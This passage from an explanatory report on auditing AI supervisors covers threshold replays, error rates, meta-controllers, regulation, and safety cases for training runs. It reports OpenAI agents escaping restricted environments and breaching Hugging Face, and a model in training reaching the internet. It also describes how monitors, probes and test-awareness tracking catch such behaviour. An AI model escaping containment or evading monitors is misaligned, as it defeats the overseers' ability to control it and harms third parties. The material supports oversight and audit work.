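With such entries, an auditor can ask what another threshold would have done. The program takes the stored telemetry, applies the new threshold and compares the new decisions with the old. Suppose a log contains 1,000 actions, each with a risk score, and reviewers have since found that 10 of them were harmful:

| Stop actions that score above | Stops | Harmful actions stopped | False stops |
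|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 8 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 9 | 191 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 catches two more harmful actions but causes 38 more false stops. Lowering it again catches one more harmful action and causes another 139 false stops. A designer can use the log to choose a threshold without risking anything in the real system.

A replay is less reliable the further it departs from what happened. If the new gate would have blocked an action that the old one let through, everything later in the log might have gone differently, since a blocked agent usually tries something else. If the new threshold is looser, the log also lacks outcomes for the actions that the old one blocked. A supervisor that makes partly random choices needs several replays of each case. Rao and Advani's manager is an example, because its language model ran at a temperature (a setting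 for randomness) of 0.6.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitors and tested them on a replay of the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the replay the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The timing of the first alert is fairly trustworthy, because nothing in the recording would have changed before it. But OpenAI improved the monitors in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of incident. Diario TI adds that OpenAI made the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

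An incident in September is better evidence, since the monitors had no advance information about it. When a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These figures also come from OpenAI.

An alert prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert signals a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, and it is easy to audit because the log needs to include only the time of the alert, the time of the decision and any evidence that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates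 that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers.

### Counting missed and false stops

A gate that stops things has two error rates. The false-stop rate is the share of harmless cases it stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. False stops are easy to find because somebody usually complains. To find misses, an auditor has to look at cases nobody flagged.

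OpenAI uses random sampling to audit its probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and use less compute than its other monitors. The company isn't yet sure that the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to another model for review.

If 100,000 cases pass unflagged and reviewers find 3 harmful ones in a random sample of 5,000, the best estimate is 60 harmful cases in total, though sampling error makes anything from about 12 to 175 plausible. If the reviewers find none, there could still plausibly be as many as 60. Both calculations assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful case they see, but a reviewing model may miss the same kinds of cases as the probes.

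The auditor should also calculate the error rates separately for each group of people that the gate affects. In this invented example, a gate screens requests to a language model:

| Language of the request | Harmless requests | Wrongly stopped | Harmful requests | Wrongly let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Other | 100 | 8 (8%) | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| All | 1,100 | 18 (1.6%) | 45 | 6 (13%) |

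The false-stop rate is 1.6% overall but 8% for people who write in other languages, eight times the rate for English. Average accuracy similarly hid the disparities among classifiers that abstain. Because there are only 100 requests in other languages, their true rate could be from 4% to 15%, but even 4% would be well above the rate for English. Two misses out of five are too few to support any conclusion, so the auditor would need to collect more harmful examples before comparing the miss rates.

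### Matching a learned gate to known events

A learned gate has no hand-written threshold, but an auditor can still test whether it opens at sensible times. The test requires recordings in which those times are known. Kobayashi and colleagues, for example, compared their metacontroller's switches with known goal changes.

1. Mark the known events in the recording.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as five steps before or after each event.
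3. Calculate the share of events that have an opening nearby and the share of openings that have an event nearby.
4. Compare both figures with those for openings at random times.

Suppose a recording of 1,000 steps contains 10 well-separated goal changes. The gate opens 12 times, and 9 of those openings each fall close to a different change. The gate has found 90% of the changes, and 75% of its openings were justified. The tolerance windows cover 110 steps, so about one of 12 random openings would fall inside them. The auditor needs both percentages because a gate that was always open would find every change, but only 11% of its openings would be near one.

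A gate can open and shut at the right times without having any effect. To test for an effect, the auditor has to hold the gate open or shut and see whether the network's behaviour changes. For tasks without clear events, such as writing a report, the auditor has nothing to compare the gate's timing with.

### Three decisions of a trained meta-controller

Vu and colleagues published individual decisions made by their meta-controller, including bad ones, so outsiders can examine a trained supervisor case by case, which is rarely possible. Their system answers questions with a small team of language-model agents, some of which specialise in a subject. For each new question, the meta-controller either retains the current team or resamples, which means it calls a more expensive language model, the Architect, to put together a new one. The examples come from GPQA, a set of very difficult science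 questions.

| Question | Team in place | Decision | Team afterwards | Answer | Verdict of Vu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing reagents in an organic reaction | Generalist and theoretical physicist | Resample | Specialist in organic spectroscopy | Right | Rational |
| Products of a Cope rearrangement, a reaction in organic chemistry | Generalist and theoretical physicist | Retain | The same | Wrong | Irrational |
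| Orbital periods of two planets | Theoretical physicist | Resample | The same | Right | Irrational |

For the question about the planets, the meta-controller consulted the Architect unnecessarily, because the team already suited the question and the Architect chose the same team again. An auditor who looked only at the answer would approve of the meta-controller's decision, so judging it also requires comparing the team with the question.

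The two chemistry questions are harder to explain because the meta-controller had the same unsuitable team both times and made opposite decisions. The published record gives the question, the team, the action and the outcome, but not the probability that the meta-controller gave to each action. The program draws the action at random, so if the meta-controller gave resampling a probability of 70%, it would still retain the team three times out of ten. The mistake about the Cope rearrangement could therefore come from a bad rule or an unlucky draw, and we can't tell which from the record. We also can't tell whether a new team would have answered correctly. The log for a supervisor that draws its actions at random needs to include the probabilities as well as the decision.

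The training formula reveals something that the three cases do not. The reward is

R = s · w − λC

where s is the score for the answer, C the cost, and λ the weight given to the cost. The factor w is higher when the decision suits the match between question and team. If the answer is wrong and s is 0, w drops out and only the cost remains. A sensible decision to resample then earns less than a foolish decision to retain, because calling the Architect costs extra. On questions that the system would get wrong anyway, training therefore favours keeping an unsuitable team. An inspector can find this weakness on paper, without a single log entry.

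Vu and colleagues also compared the meta-controller with other ways of deciding, on 359 questions:

| How the system decides | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.3% | $1.05 |
| Resample if the similarity of question and team is below 0.2 | 59.6% | $1.21 |
| Always resample | 62.7% | $2.00 |
| Ask a language model | 62.5% | $3.74 |
| Trained meta-controller | 62.8% | $0.88 |

The top three accuracies differ by about one question, so the meta-controller's advantage is its lower cost. The similarity rule is the easiest to inspect because it consists of one number, but it got about 11 fewer questions right and cost more. The comparison includes only one threshold, and another might narrow the gap.

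The researchers used the language model's decisions as a stand-in for ideal ones and counted where the meta-controller disagreed. On GPQA, the meta-controller often kept a team that the language model would have replaced. On MMLU, a broader set of questions, it also resampled unnecessarily. Such a comparison finds cases worth reading, but a disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since the language model's own decisions didn't lead to more correct answers.

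### Testing and constraining System M

Dupoux and colleagues divide the tests for their proposed architecture into unit tests, which examine one component alone, and integration tests, which examine the whole system. The unit tests for System M would check for efficient switching in a changing environment and for the emergence of learning through communication and imagination. An agent could pass all of these tests even if nobody had read the rule it uses.

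The researchers also say that the more freedom a system has to explore, the harder it becomes to guarantee that it keeps to its intended aims. They suggest that this may require explicit auditing and the ability to intervene in or constrain System M, but they do not say how this would be done.

Some of the methods above would work for System M. Its rule is a table, so if its inputs fall into a limited number of levels, a program could check every row for dangerous settings, such as one that connects the muscles while the agent is rehearsing an imagined action. An auditor could also match switching times to known events in a simulator. Inspection would be harder, because the outer loop selects the rule by its results without recording reasons.

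If the owner can intervene, "hard-wired" has to mean that the agent cannot alter its rule but its owner can. Somebody then has to decide which people count as the owner and what they may change without asking anyone else.

### Who may change a threshold

A threshold is one number in a file, but changing it can matter as much as rewriting the rule. In the gate that compares claims with the original model's beliefs, raising the threshold from 6 to 8 would increase the ratio of probabilities required to stop a claim from about 400 to about 3,000, so many more false claims would pass.

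One sensible arrangement lets the person on duty tighten a safety gate immediately but loosen it only with the approval of a second person, preferably one who does not gain from faster work. The controlled network should have no access to the setting. Each change should be logged separately, with a reason and a replay of recent cases. For deferral, even a stricter threshold is not automatically safe, because it can send a doctor more cases than she can read well.

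OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows, and that a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross one. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. The suggested measure is perplexity, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them or use them to verify that the company is keeping to a limit.

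### Official rules for systems that change

Medical regulators had to settle who may approve changes before most other authorities did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit such a plan with its application. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
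- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how it will manage data, retrain the model and evaluate performance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new application for each. The test criteria in the protocol serve as the threshold of a learning gate, and an update that fails them should not reach patients. The manufacturer cannot relax the criteria on its own, because a change to the plan generally needs a new submission. Approving the rule for changing the model, instead of every new version, partly solves the problem that test results apply to only one set of weights. This works best for changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance, so a model that learns every day from whatever it encounters would be hard to fit into such a plan.

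Similarly, Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act does not require a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system keeps learning, if the provider specified the changes at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires developers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the input for later operation. High-risk systems include many used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring.

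Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor the systems in use. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

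The logging duty is less specific than the six fields above. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and it does not mention thresholds or rule versions. A provider could probably comply with a log that records what the system did but doesn't let an auditor replay its decisions under another threshold.

### Safety cases for training runs

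These rules mostly concern products, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

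A safety case acts as a learning gate by allowing training to continue only if there is an argument that the run is safe. A case claiming that a model cannot reach the internet, for example, must include evidence, such as failed attempts to break out, and state its assumptions. An auditor can then dispute a particular step in the argument instead of a general impression that the run is safe.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express, they include tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block a run, and an alert system that calls a person and automatically pauses the run before it causes harm. The guidelines also keep a model's written reasoning away from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning,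 not to the use of finished models.

OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. By 18 November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore still writes and judges the safety case when it wants to continue a run.

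Outside assessors could make this more like an audit. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

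OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions, so readers can learn that something is missing, which an internal review does not offer. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's earlier promise of access equal to an employee's.

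### What ChatGPT users could see of its router

Ordinary users have far less access than an assessor. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. According to the GPT-5 system card, a router based this choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router was a meta-controller that served hundreds of millions of people and kept learning after release, because OpenAI continued to train it on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred.

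Users could see the answer and usually whether the model had taken time to reason, but not the router's measurements, threshold or version. Altman said that the switching had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Users could not tell from the outside whether the router was faulty or the model was weak. OpenAI then promised to make it clearer which model was answering, and soon let users choose between automatic, fast and reasoning modes.

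A second dispute followed in September 2025, when users who had selected an older model, GPT-4o, noticed that ChatGPT answered some emotional messages with a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system switched models message by message for sensitive topics, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This disclosure is weak because users have to suspect a switch before they ask, and the answer comes from the system whose routing is in question. A label on each message, written by the router's own software, would give users the decision field of a log entry. An auditor would still need the other five fields to find out whether the router treats some groups of users worse than others.
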